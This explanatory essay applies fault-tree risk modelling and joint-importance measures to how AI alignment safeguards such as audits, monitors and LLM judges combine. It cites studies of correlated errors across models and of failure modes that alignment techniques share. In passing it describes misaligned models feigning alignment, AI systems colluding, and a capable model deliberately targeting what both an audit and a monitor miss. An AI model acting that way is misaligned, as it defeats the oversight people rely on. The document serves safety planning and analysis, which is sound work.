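# Complementarity and Joint Importance among AI Alignment Research Directions

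## How risk models rank safeguards one at a time

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to detect systems that don't. Some researchers build interpretability tools for examining a model's internal workings. Others design audits, evaluations and monitoring, or work on theory that may become useful years later. Two research directions are complements when progress on both reduces risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and substitutes when it reduces risk by less. Joint importance, a term from reliability engineering, measures this dependence in a quantitative risk model.

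The dependence matters to anyone deciding what to fund. An interpretability tool prevents harm only if somebody uses it in an audit and somebody acts on the findings, so a planner who scores the tool on its own may give it the wrong score. Still, the industries with the longest experience of modelling risk score safeguards individually as standard practice, and the case for a more complicated method starts from how that practice works.

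### Fault trees

Nuclear and aerospace engineers do much of this work with fault trees, which are diagrams that run backward from one harm to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the method in 1962, according to *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024). Its first large application was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. That study broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them into a single estimate, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes an early Apollo calculation that gave an unacceptably low chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. The result discouraged NASA from quantitative risk analysis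 until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

The top event is the harm at the top of the tree, and R is its probability. The basic events at the bottom are single failures or occurrences that the analyst does not break down further, each with its own probability x. Logic gates connect the basic events to the top event. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. If the inputs are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate with two inputs gives x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Subtracting x₁x₂ avoids double-counting the cases in which both inputs occur.

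A small invented example, the three-safeguard example, is enough to show how all this works. Suppose a company trains a model that may be misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers did not intend. Before release the company runs an alignment audit, an investigation meant to find such aims. After release a monitor checks what the model does and can stop it. Harm occurs only if the model is misaligned AND the audit fails AND the monitor fails. The audit needs a working interpretability tool and a sound procedure for using it, so it fails if the tool fails OR the procedure fails. That gives

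R = m(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)x₃

with m = 0.1 for a misaligned model, x₁ = 0.9 for a tool failure, x₂ = 0.8 for a procedure failure and x₃ = 0.5 for a monitor failure. The audit fails with probability 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.98, which is to say almost always, and R = 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.049.

These four numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, which is doubtful because a model that can fool auditors may well be able to fool a monitor. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to include such a dependence in the definition of the event. Under that definition, x₃ would be the probability that the monitor misses a misaligned model that has already passed the audit.

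The audit needs both of its parts, but it sits on an OR gate because the tree tracks failures, and the failure of either part is enough to make the audit fail. If either a good tool or a good procedure were enough on its own, the gate would be an AND, the audit would fail with probability 0.72, and R would be 0.036. In real alignment work it is often unclear which gate is right. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by AI far more intelligent than humans, and they labelled two of its gates "AND/OR?". They could not tell whether making such a system's goals safe would take every measure in that part of the diagram or just one. They single this out as a key uncertainty. No amount of data on any single safeguard would settle it, because it concerns how safeguards combine.

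Two more terms describe combinations. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic events that together cause the top event. The example has two of them:

- misaligned model, tool failure, monitor failure
- misaligned model, procedure failure, monitor failure

A path set, by contrast, is a set of basic events whose prevention is enough to prevent the top event. A monitor that never failed would prevent the harm, so monitor failure is a path set by itself, and so is the misaligned model. Tool failure alone is not a path set, because an audit with a perfect tool still fails if the auditors follow a bad procedure. The path set for the audit therefore contains both tool failure and procedure failure.

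### Where research enters the tree

A research direction enters the model as a change in one or more failure probabilities, not as a basic event. Barrett and Baum represent a policy of encouraging AI safety research as a decision node, a box outside the fault tree with arrows running into the tree. They draw a separate arrow to each bottom event because the effect may differ between events. Their full model has 30 of these arrows, and they assign no numbers to any of them. They suggest that encouragement might be fairly effective at getting developers to at least attempt a mathematical safety proof before a system starts improving itself. But it might do little about flawed theory once self-improvement is under way, because there might not be time to develop better theory.

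In the three-safeguard example, each project would lower the failure probability of one safeguard. One project would lower the tool's from 0.9 to 0.2, another the procedure's from 0.8 to 0.1, and a third the monitor's from 0.5 to 0.25.

The tool project alone lowers the audit's failure probability to 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.84, which reduces R from 0.049 to 0.042, a cut of 0.007. The procedure project alone lowers the failure probability to 0.91 and R to 0.0455, a cut of 0.0035. The monitor project halves x₃ and therefore R, a cut of 0.0245. That is 3.5 times the cut from the tool project, the next most effective, even though the monitor project makes by far the smallest technical improvement.

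### Three measures of importance

Analysts often have to rank safeguards before anyone has proposed a particular project. For that they use importance measures, which they can calculate from the tree and its present probabilities. Two analysts at Finland's nuclear regulator, Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, write the common measures in a form that makes them easy to compare. Hold every other probability fixed, and R is a straight line in the probability x of the event under study:

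R = ax + b

Here b is the risk that would remain if the event never happened, and a is the slope. For the tool, a = 0.01 and b = 0.04, which gives 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.04 = 0.049.

Fussell-Vesely importance, or FV, is the fraction of present risk that would vanish if the event could never happen:

FV = (R − R with x = 0) / R = ax / (ax + b)

This measure gives the share of today's risk that a perfect fix would remove. For the tool, that share is 0.009 / 0.049, or 0.18.

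Risk achievement worth, or RAW, is the risk with the event certain to happen, divided by present risk:

RAW = (R with x = 1) / R = (a + b) / (ax + b)

RAW measures how much worse things would be without the safeguard. In *Importance Measures*, lecture slides from the Politecnico di Milano, Naseri calls FV a measure of risk significance and RAW a measure of safety significance. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend RAW for contingency planning because it identifies the failures that would do the most harm if they occurred.

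Birnbaum importance is the rate at which R changes as x changes, which is just the slope:

Birnbaum importance = ∂R/∂x = (R with x = 1) − (R with x = 0) = a

The mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed this measure in 1969, according to Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events*. It gives the return on each unit of improvement. Because the line is straight, the return is the same for large and small improvements, so multiplying the slope by the size of a project's improvement gives the project's exact value, provided nothing else in the tree changes at the same time. That value is 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 for the tool and 0.098 × 0.25 = 0.0245 for the monitor.

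| Basic event | Probability now | FV | RAW | Birnbaum importance | Probability after project | Risk cut by that project alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is misaligned | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.49 | no project | – |
| Tool fails | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.007 |
| Procedure fails | 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.02 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0035 |
| Monitor fails | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.098 | 0.25 | 0.0245 |

The misaligned model ranks first or ties for first in the table, as one would expect of an event that every route to harm includes. But none of the three projects makes misalignment less likely, so they have to be compared using the other rows.

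RAW works badly here because it gives the tool and the procedure the same score, and that score is close to 1. The scores are equal because the audit is certain to fail if either one fails. They are close to 1 because the audit already fails 98 percent of the time, so losing either one can barely raise the risk. Engineers developed these measures for equipment that nearly always works, where it is informative to ask what would happen if a pump were gone. Removing an immature safeguard changes the risk very little, however much the safeguard might reduce it once it worked.

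RAW also adds less information to FV than their wide use together would suggest. Laitonen and Niemelä derive the relation RAW = 1 + FV(1/x − 1), where x is the event's probability, so an analyst who knows x and FV can calculate RAW without looking at the tree. The tool's figures fit this relation, since 1 + 0.18 × (1/0.9 − 1) = 1.02.

Their other complaint is that FV and RAW are ratios to present risk, so they can change even when the event itself has not. Their example is a line with one pump, one valve and one pipe, which fails with a probability of about 0.01. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel lowers that probability to about 0.00002. The pipe is exactly as reliable as before and its Birnbaum importance is still 1, but its FV rises from 0.001 to 0.47 and its RAW from 99 to about 47,000.

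Laitonen and Niemelä conclude that analysts are better off using Birnbaum importance together with the failure probability. Haugen and Rausand note that Birnbaum importance ignores the event's own probability, which they say one may regard as a weakness. The two positions are compatible for choosing research. A planner needs Birnbaum importance to see how much each unit of improvement would help, and the event's probability to see how much improvement is possible.

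### Two definitions of Fussell-Vesely importance

Other sources may define FV differently. Haugen and Rausand define it as the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given that the top event has occurred. They call the risk-reduction form given above criticality importance. SAPHIRE, a risk assessment program that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, mixes the two definitions. Smith, Wood and colleagues (2006), in *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Technical Reference*, describe FV in terms of cut sets but calculate it by setting the event's probability to zero and taking the difference.

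The difference between the two definitions hardly matters when failures are rare. Naseri considers a system that fails if either of its two components fails, with failure probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04. The first component's importance is 0.3378 by cut sets and 0.3243 by risk reduction. The values differ because the cut-set definition counts the first component as a contributor when both have failed, even though repairing it alone would not restore the system.

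In the three-safeguard example, failures are common and the two forms of FV differ widely. The tool's importance is (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5) / 0.049, or 0.92, by cut sets and 0.18 by risk reduction. The procedure's importance is 0.82 by cut sets and 0.08 by risk reduction. Both figures for the tool are correct. The tool has failed in 92 percent of the cases in which harm occurs, but a perfect tool would have prevented only 18 percent of those cases, because the procedure had failed in the rest. Since this section is about what an improvement would achieve, FV from here on means the risk-reduction form.

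### From a ranking to a choice

Ranking events one at a time has a good record in engineering. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than a fifth of the basic events accounted for more than 90 percent of the top event's probability. Importances also tend to fall into clusters that differ by orders of magnitude, so the ranking holds even with quite rough data. They credit allocation by importance with cutting the resources spent on activities such as testing and maintenance by as much as 40 percent in some industries, without increasing risk.

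Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can list the ways a system might fail before it does. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption a poor fit for language models, which operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. They add that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for deciding which mitigations come first. A fault tree for alignment research can therefore help analysts reason about structure, but it can't give precise probabilities.

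Each measure also holds everything else in the tree fixed, a limit that better data would not remove. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that analysts doing sensitivity studies usually change one parameter at a time and only sometimes change two or more together to study how they interact. Naseri lists as a drawback that the standard measures rank individual events and do not apply directly to groups, so analysts have had to develop separate versions for groups. *Deciding with Thresholds* (Borgonovo and Cillo, 2017) reports the risk analyst Youngblood's observation that the components ranked as important may not include a complete path set, so a designer could protect every item near the top of the list and still lack a combination that prevents the accident.

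In the three-safeguard example, all three measures rank the monitor first among the safeguards. FV and Birnbaum importance rank the tool second and the procedure last, while RAW ties them. The projects cut risk in the same order, by 0.0245 for the monitor, 0.007 for the tool and 0.0035 for the procedure. A planner with money for two projects who followed this ranking would fund the monitor and the tool, but those may not be the best two.

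## When two improvements complement each other and when they substitute

To choose the best two projects, a planner has to calculate the risk each pair would leave. Funding the monitor and the tool lowers the audit's failure probability to 0.84 and the monitor's to 0.25, so R falls from 0.049 to 0.1 × 0.84 × 0.25 = 0.021. Funding the tool and the procedure doesn't change the monitor's failure probability, but it lowers the audit's from 0.98 to 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.28, so R falls to 0.014.

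| Pair of projects | Risk left | Cut by the pair | Sum of the separate cuts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and procedure | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.0105 | +0.0245 |
| Tool and monitor | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.0315 | −0.0035 |
| Procedure and monitor | 0.02275 | 0.02625 | 0.028 | −0.00175 |

The best pair includes the procedure, whose project has the smallest effect on its own, and leaves out the monitor, which ranked first among the safeguards on all three importance measures. A planner who chose the two top-ranked projects would be left with 50 percent more risk than one who chose the best pair.

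The individual scores are still correct. A better tool changes the outcome only when the auditors follow a sound procedure. They do this 20 percent of the time now, so the tool project is worth 0.007. After the procedure project, they would follow a sound procedure 90 percent of the time, and the same tool project would be worth 0.0315.

### Joint importance

Joint importance is the rate at which one event's Birnbaum importance, the slope ∂R/∂xᵢ, changes as the probability of a second event changes:

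Joint importance = ∂²R / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Hong and Lie (1993) introduced the measure for pairs of links in a network in *Joint reliability-importance of two edges in an undirected network*. Chang and Chen report in *Joint Structural Importance in Consecutive-k Systems* that Hagstrom proposed it independently.

Calculating it takes no calculus. If the events are independent, R is a straight line in each probability, so it is enough to know R in four cases:

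Joint importance = R(1,1) − R(1,0) − R(0,1) + R(0,0)

The first position is for event i and the second for event j, with 1 meaning that the event is certain and 0 that it cannot happen. For the tool and the procedure, the formula gives 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0 = −0.05. This is the difference between two slopes. The tool's slope is 0 when the procedure always fails, because the tool then makes no difference to R, and 0.05 when the procedure is perfect. The result is negative because the tool matters less as the procedure gets worse. For the tool and the monitor, the formula gives 0.1 − 0 − 0.08 + 0 = 0.02, and for the procedure and the monitor it gives 0.01.

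Joint importance also gives the exact effect of two projects of any size. If they lower the two probabilities by dᵢ and dⱼ, then

cut by the pair = sum of the separate cuts − joint importance × dᵢ × dⱼ

For the tool and the procedure, that is 0.0105 + 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.035, as in the table.

Because the last term multiplies the two improvements, it shrinks quickly when both are small. Suppose each project lowered its failure probability by 0.1 instead of 0.7. The tool project alone would cut R by 0.001 and the procedure project alone by 0.0005. The pair would cut it by 0.002, a third more than the sum of the separate cuts. The full projects together cut R by more than three times the sum of their separate cuts. Two small pilots would therefore give a funder a poor idea of the full projects' combined effect.

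The sign of joint importance depends on whether the model measures risk or reliability. Most of the literature uses reliability, where p = 1 − x is the probability that a part works and 1 − R is the reliability of the whole system. Replacing x with p for both events reverses the sign twice, which leaves it unchanged, but replacing R with 1 − R reverses it once more. The tool and the procedure therefore have a joint importance of −0.05 in terms of risk and +0.05 in terms of reliability. *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature* (Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi, 2017) attributes the economic vocabulary to Hagstrom, who called two components reliability complements if their joint importance is non-negative and reliability substitutes if it is non-positive. In a risk model the rule is reversed, so complements have negative joint importance, and applying the reliability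 rule there would lead to recommending the wrong pairs.

Hong and Lie assumed independent failures. Armstrong (1995), in *Joint reliability-importance of components*, dropped that assumption and found that covariance terms can enter the calculation but the signs keep their meaning. The four-point formula also still holds, with its terms written as conditional probabilities, as Eryilmaz and colleagues do. For instance, R(1,1) becomes the probability of harm given that both failures have occurred.

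### Reading the sign from the structure

Two simple systems show why joint importance can be positive or negative. A series system works only when both of its parts work, so its reliability is p₁p₂ and the joint reliability importance of the parts is +1. The parts are complements because improving one helps only when the other works. A parallel system works when either part does, so its reliability is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ and the joint reliability importance is −1. These parts are substitutes because improving one helps only when the other has failed.

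Chang and Chen extend both results to n parts of equal reliability p. The joint importance of any two parts is pⁿ⁻² in a series system and −(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² in a parallel system. If each part works half the time, the joint importance of two parts in series is 0.25 when the system has four parts and 0.004 when it has ten. Repairing two of ten unreliable parts in series achieves almost nothing if the other eight stay unreliable, so an analyst who checked only pairs could miss a combination of improvements that works only when all of them are made.

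In a fault tree where each basic event appears only once, the lowest gate above two events determines whether improvements to them are complements or substitutes. They are complements if it is an OR gate and substitutes if it is an AND gate. Gates higher up can weaken the interaction but can't reverse it. The lowest gate above both the tool and the procedure is the audit's OR gate, so improvements to them are complements. The lowest gate above the monitor and either of them is the AND gate below the top event, so improving the monitor is a substitute for improving either one. In *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems*, Dewan and Jain prove a matching result for systems made of chains and redundant groups that must all work: two components are substitutes only if they belong to the same redundant group.

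This is why the "AND/OR?" gates in Barrett and Baum's tree are a serious gap. Suppose either a good tool or a good procedure were enough for a successful audit. R would start at 0.036, and the tool project alone would cut it by 0.028, the procedure project alone by 0.0315, and both together by 0.035. Once a planner had funded the procedure, the tool would add only 0.0035. The projects, their failure probabilities and the combined cut are the same as before, but the two projects are now strong substitutes.

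Other gates have no fixed sign. Imagine a company that holds back a model if at least two out of three independent tests flag it. If test i flags a misaligned model with probability pᵢ, the company catches such a model with probability

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

and the joint importance of the first two tests, again in reliability terms, is 1 − 2p₃. If the third test flags only 20 percent of misaligned models, the value is +0.6. The first two tests usually have to supply both flags themselves, so they are complements. If the third test flags 90 percent, the value is −0.8, because one more flag is usually enough. The sign changes at p₃ = 0.5. Hong, Koo and Lie worked out where it changes for a wider class of such systems in *Joint reliability importance of k-out-of-n systems* (2002). Two research directions can thus turn from complements into substitutes because somebody improved a third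 one.

The rule about gates also fails when one basic event appears in several places in a tree. Hong, Koo and Lie, in *Computation of joint reliability importance of two gate events*, show that repeated events make the gates above them statistically dependent, and derive a separate formula for that case. Such repetition could easily arise in alignment work. If the monitor relied on the same interpretability tool as the audit, a tool failure would disable both, and R would become m(x₁ + (1 − x₁)x₂x₃), with x₃ now covering only the monitor's other failures. The joint importance of the tool and the monitor would then be −0.08 instead of +0.02, so work on the tool and work on the monitor would become complements.

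### Absolute and proportional risk

Independent layers are substitutes when risk reduction is measured in absolute terms, but not when it is measured proportionally. The monitor project halves R whatever state the audit is in. The tool project alone leaves 86 percent of the risk, the monitor project alone leaves 50 percent, and together they leave 43 percent, the product of those two fractions, so neither changes the other's proportional effect. In absolute terms, the monitor project cuts R by 0.0245 if it comes first but by 0.021 if it comes after the tool project, because there is less risk left to halve.

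The tool and the procedure are complements on both scales. The tool alone leaves 86 percent of the risk, and the procedure alone leaves 93 percent. Multiplying these figures gives 80 percent, but the two together leave 29 percent.

The proportional test uses the mixed derivative of log R instead of that of R. For independent layers, log R is a sum with a separate term for each layer, so the mixed derivative is zero. The procedure and the tool still interact because they share the term log(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂).

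After audits improve, a monitor can therefore remove the same proportion of the remaining risk as before but reduce the probability of harm by a smaller absolute amount. The absolute scale is the one to use for choosing projects, because expected harm depends on the probability itself. The proportional scale is useful when nobody knows m, the probability of misalignment, because m cancels out of every ratio. For example, the tool and procedure projects leave 29 percent of the risk whether m is 0.1 or 0.001.

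### Separate hazards

The three safeguards all stand on one route to harm. Some research directions deal with different hazards altogether, such as a misaligned model on the one hand and the theft of a model by criminals on the other. If either hazard is enough to cause the harm, they meet at an OR gate:

R = h₁ + h₂ − h₁h₂

Work on the two hazards is complementary, because preventing one does no good if the other causes the harm anyway. This effect is stronger when the hazards are more probable. If each has a probability of 0.1, then R is 0.19. Eliminating one hazard cuts R by 0.09, and eliminating both cuts it by 0.19, about 6 percent more than the sum of the separate cuts. If each has a probability of 0.5, then R is 0.75. Eliminating one cuts R by 0.25, and eliminating both cuts it by 0.75, which is 50 percent more than the sum.

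People do not seem to handle the large-risk case well. In an experiment by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, participants divided a fixed budget among several independent risks to humanity's survival. They spread the money more evenly than was optimal and gave too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival. Suppose humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the first figure to 9 percent is better than raising the second to 80 percent, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6 percent rather than 3.2 percent. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths advise against showing decision makers one option at a time and suggest showing them whole allocations, each with its effect on total risk.

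A commenter on Elga's summary replied that the example behind the results was extreme, with a chance of survival below 0.1 percent, and that small risks add up. Elga agreed that the effect is modest when every hazard is unlikely. Elga calculated that a small improvement against a hazard we have a 90 percent chance of surviving is worth 10 percent more than the same improvement against one we have a 99 percent chance of surviving. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of AI risk, so a planner who puts the risk from each hazard below about 10 percent can add up the reductions in risk from separate hazards, but one who puts it near 50 percent can't.

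### Shared causes

So far every failure has been independent of the others, and for redundant layers that is the assumption most likely to be false. Take two layers that each fail about a tenth of the time, either of which is enough to prevent a harm. If their failures were independent, both would fail together with a probability of about 0.01. Now suppose that some single cause, perhaps a gap in the data that both layers learned from, disables both of them with a probability of 0.02, and that each also fails by itself with a probability of 0.08. Each layer still fails about a tenth of the time, but

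P(both fail) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.026

The common cause accounts for only a fifth of each layer's failures but three quarters of the joint failures. Removing it would lower the probability of joint failure to 0.0064, a reduction of about 0.02. Removing all of one layer's own failures would lower it to 0.02, a reduction of about 0.006, which is less than a third as much. Removing the other layer's own failures as well would not lower it further, because the common cause would still make both layers fail.

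*Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa, 2024) makes the same point in Boolean algebra. If failures A and B can each come about independently or through a shared cause X, then "A and B" reduces to "both independent failures, or X". A minimal cut set that seems to need several unlikely events may therefore need only one. According to the paper, much of the work in risk analysis is searching for such links, such as a shared power supply, a harsh environment or a design error. Many older nuclear plants have identical sets of backup equipment, which met the regulator's requirement that a plant withstand any single failure but left the backups vulnerable to failing together for the same reason.

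Correlated failures can raise or lower a system's risk. *Joint reliability importance of k-out-of-n systems* shows that covariance and joint importance together determine the error an analyst makes by treating two dependent components as independent. If failures tend to coincide, the true risk is higher than the calculated risk for a system with redundant layers, and lower for a system whose parts must all work. For example, if the tool and the procedure tended to fail in the same audits, more audits would have neither failure.

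Software engineers have known for decades that separate teams make the same mistakes. In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same program without contact. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 versions of the program, written by agents using different models and programming languages, on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification that all the agents worked from.

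Redundancy still helped a good deal. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once per million inputs.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports figures for safeguards much like the ones in the example, gates that check an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. One gate was a set of fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action, and the others were language models acting as judges. On 560 actions that the gates should have blocked, two judges each missed 10.5 percent, and 5.2 percent got past both. If their misses were independent, about 1.1 percent would have. The fixed rules missed 13.4 percent and one of the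 judges missed 10.5 percent, but only 1.3 percent got past both, about what independence predicts.

In the simple two-layer model, a common cause with a probability of about 0.05 would reproduce the judges' results and explain nearly half of each judge's misses. Yang warns against inferring a shared mechanism from such numbers, because some actions may just be hard for any judge. Difficulty accounted for an estimated 32 to 62 percent of the overlap in misses, depending on the method. The risk is the same whether the overlap comes from a shared mechanism or from difficulty, but the remedy differs, because retraining one judge on different data would do little about actions that are hard for every judge.

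Yang's results also show that scoring a layer by itself can be misleading. Extra rules reduced the rule layer's own misses by 20 percent under the stricter count, but they caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 percent of the dangerous actions, but it caught a few that all three judges in a stack had missed.

Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*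 (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Today's models are much stronger than those in either study, so if the trend has continued, the problem is now worse.

Looking inside the models does not automatically solve the problem either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on two models judging the same fixed claims. The probes' errors were at least as correlated across models as the errors in the models' answers, and were harder to detect.

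Strong enough dependence between the audit's and the monitor's failures would change the best pair of projects in the three-safeguard example. At present this dependence hardly matters, because nearly every misaligned model gets past the audit anyway. After the tool and procedure projects, the audit would fail 28 percent of the time and the monitor 50 percent. If every model that passed the audit also escaped the monitor, both would fail 28 percent of the time instead of 14 percent, and R would be 0.028. With the same complete overlap, the tool and monitor projects would leave R at 0.025, which is slightly better. Complete overlap is an extreme assumption, however, and the tool and procedure remain the best pair until the overlap is about 70 percent of the way from independence to its maximum.

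A capable misaligned model could deliberately push the overlap in that direction. Yang measured the gates without an adaptive adversary, and cautions that near-independence on a fixed set of actions does not protect against an attacker who targets what both gates miss. Youngblood and colleagues make a similar point about cyberattacks on nuclear plants, where an adversary might cause failures that engineers would never expect to occur at random.

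### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Nobody has comparable measurements for the methods that developers use, or propose to use, to align models in the first place. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, rely on argument instead. They first consider ten techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1, any one of which is enough for safety. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together with a probability of one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1 and nine of the techniques add nothing.

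Dung and Mai then check seven techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay what safety costs
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
- models learn early in development to pretend that they are aligned
- AI systems collude with one another
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly
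- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs and the ratings steer training | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates outputs using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
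| Debate | Two AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter concepts in a model's internal activity | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | People break hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and train a stronger AI on the results | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are all easy to adopt, and they share five failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the training process all three rely on, which makes that process a common cause in the sense above. Dangerous generalization is a failure mode of every technique except Scientist AI. Debate and representation engineering share only that failure mode, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on using them together, if they turn out to be compatible. They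 also argue that research should often favor a technique that fails under different conditions from the others over a more dependable one that fails when the others do.

Debate and representation engineering have been called "complementary" in the sense that they fail in different conditions, but this is not what complements means in a risk model. When each technique works where the other fails, the two resemble fixes for separate hazards, and their benefits roughly add up. Techniques that work in the same conditions are substitutes, and the more their failures overlap, the less the second one adds.

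Some entries in the table are based on experiments. For example, researchers have produced the broad misbehavior that follows narrow training in models that had already been trained with human feedback. Most entries are judgments of plausibility, and Dung and Mai describe the analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their table and their text also disagree in places. The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a failure mode of iterated amplification, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call the technique promising partly because it has among the fewest failure modes in the table. Going by the text, it would have four instead of two and would no longer be among the techniques with the fewest.

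Even a flawless version of the table would not give a planner a probability to put in a fault tree. Two techniques can share a failure mode and still fail on different occasions, because a mark in the table means only that failure is possible in those conditions. Dung and Mai also leave out evaluations and monitoring, so their results are little help in judging whether an audit and a monitor would fail together. To estimate how often they would, researchers would have to run both safeguards on the same set of deliberately misaligned models and count how many get past both, as Yang did with dangerous actions.

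## Splitting a combined risk reduction into separate and shared parts

Comparing pairs is not enough when a planner can fund more than two projects. If all three projects in the three-safeguard example go ahead, the audit's failure probability drops to 0.28 and the monitor's to 0.25. R then falls from 0.049 to 0.007, a cut of 0.042. The separate cuts add up to only 0.035. Adding the differences for the three pairs (+0.0245, −0.0035 and −0.00175) to that sum gives 0.05425, which exceeds the present risk because it omits a term that involves all three projects at once.

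### Why the split is exact

R is a straight line in each probability because an event either happens or doesn't:

R = x × (R if the event happens) + (1 − x) × (R if it does not)

Neither of the two risks in brackets depends on x. A function is multilinear if its graph is a straight line in each variable when the others are held fixed. *The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants* (Borgonovo, 2010) proves that R is multilinear for any system, including one whose fault tree contains the same event several times. Repeating an event never makes x appear squared, because "the tool fails and the tool fails" means "the tool fails".

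When several probabilities change together, R can curve, but only through products of different probabilities. In the example,

R = mx₁x₃ + mx₂x₃ − mx₁x₂x₃

Such a formula has a limited number of products, so any change in R, however large, is a finite sum with nothing left over. The sum has one part for each project, one for each pair, one for each set of three, and so on. If C is the cut in R from a set of projects, the parts are

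part for project i = C(i)

part for the pair i, j = C(i, j) − C(i) − C(j)

part for i, j and k = C(i, j, k) − the parts for the three projects and the three pairs

Each part is whatever the smaller sets leave unexplained, so the parts add up to the whole. *Interactions and computer experiments*, by Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, explains that any function can be split this way. If R is multilinear, each part also equals, up to sign, a derivative of R multiplied by the sizes of the changes. The derivative for a pair is its joint importance.

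For the three projects the split is

0.042 = 0.007 + 0.0035 + 0.0245 + 0.0245 − 0.0035 − 0.00175 − 0.01225

The first three numbers are the separate risk reductions from the tool, the procedure and the monitor, and the next three are for the pairs. The last is the missing term, which accounts for how the monitor project changes the benefit of combining the other two. Funding the tool and the procedure together reduces risk by an extra 0.0245 if the monitor fails half the time. The monitor project halves the risk that a better audit can remove, so it also halves this extra reduction.

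When failures depend on each other, the arithmetic stays the same, but the parts are harder to interpret. Borgonovo's proof still holds if the probabilities are conditional on other failures. One component may then have several probabilities, depending on what else has failed, and each part of the split belongs to one of those conditional failures rather than to the component as a whole.

The rare-event approximation, a common simplification offered by risk programs such as SAPHIRE, distorts the results much more. It adds up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets and ignores the chance that two of them occur together. Borgonovo shows that under this approximation, events interact only if they belong to the same minimal cut set. The tool and the procedure never appear in the same one, so their joint importance becomes zero. In the example, the approximation raises R from 0.049 to 0.085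 and removes the one strong complementarity in the model. It keeps only the interactions between failures that must coincide, and improvements to those are substitutes, so an analyst who used it on immature safeguards would never find any complements.

### Individual, interaction and total effects

With n projects the full split has 2ⁿ − 1 parts, which is more than a million for 20 projects. Three numbers for each project summarize it:

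individual effect = present R − R with this project alone

total effect = R with every project except this one − R with every project

interaction effect = total effect − individual effect

A project's total effect is the sum of every part of the combined risk reduction that involves it. Dividing an effect by the combined reduction gives its share.

| Project | Individual effect | Interaction effect | Total effect | Individual share | Total share |
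|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0.0245 | −0.0175 | 0.007 | 58% | 17% |
| Tool | 0.007 | +0.00875 | 0.01575 | 17% | 37.5% |
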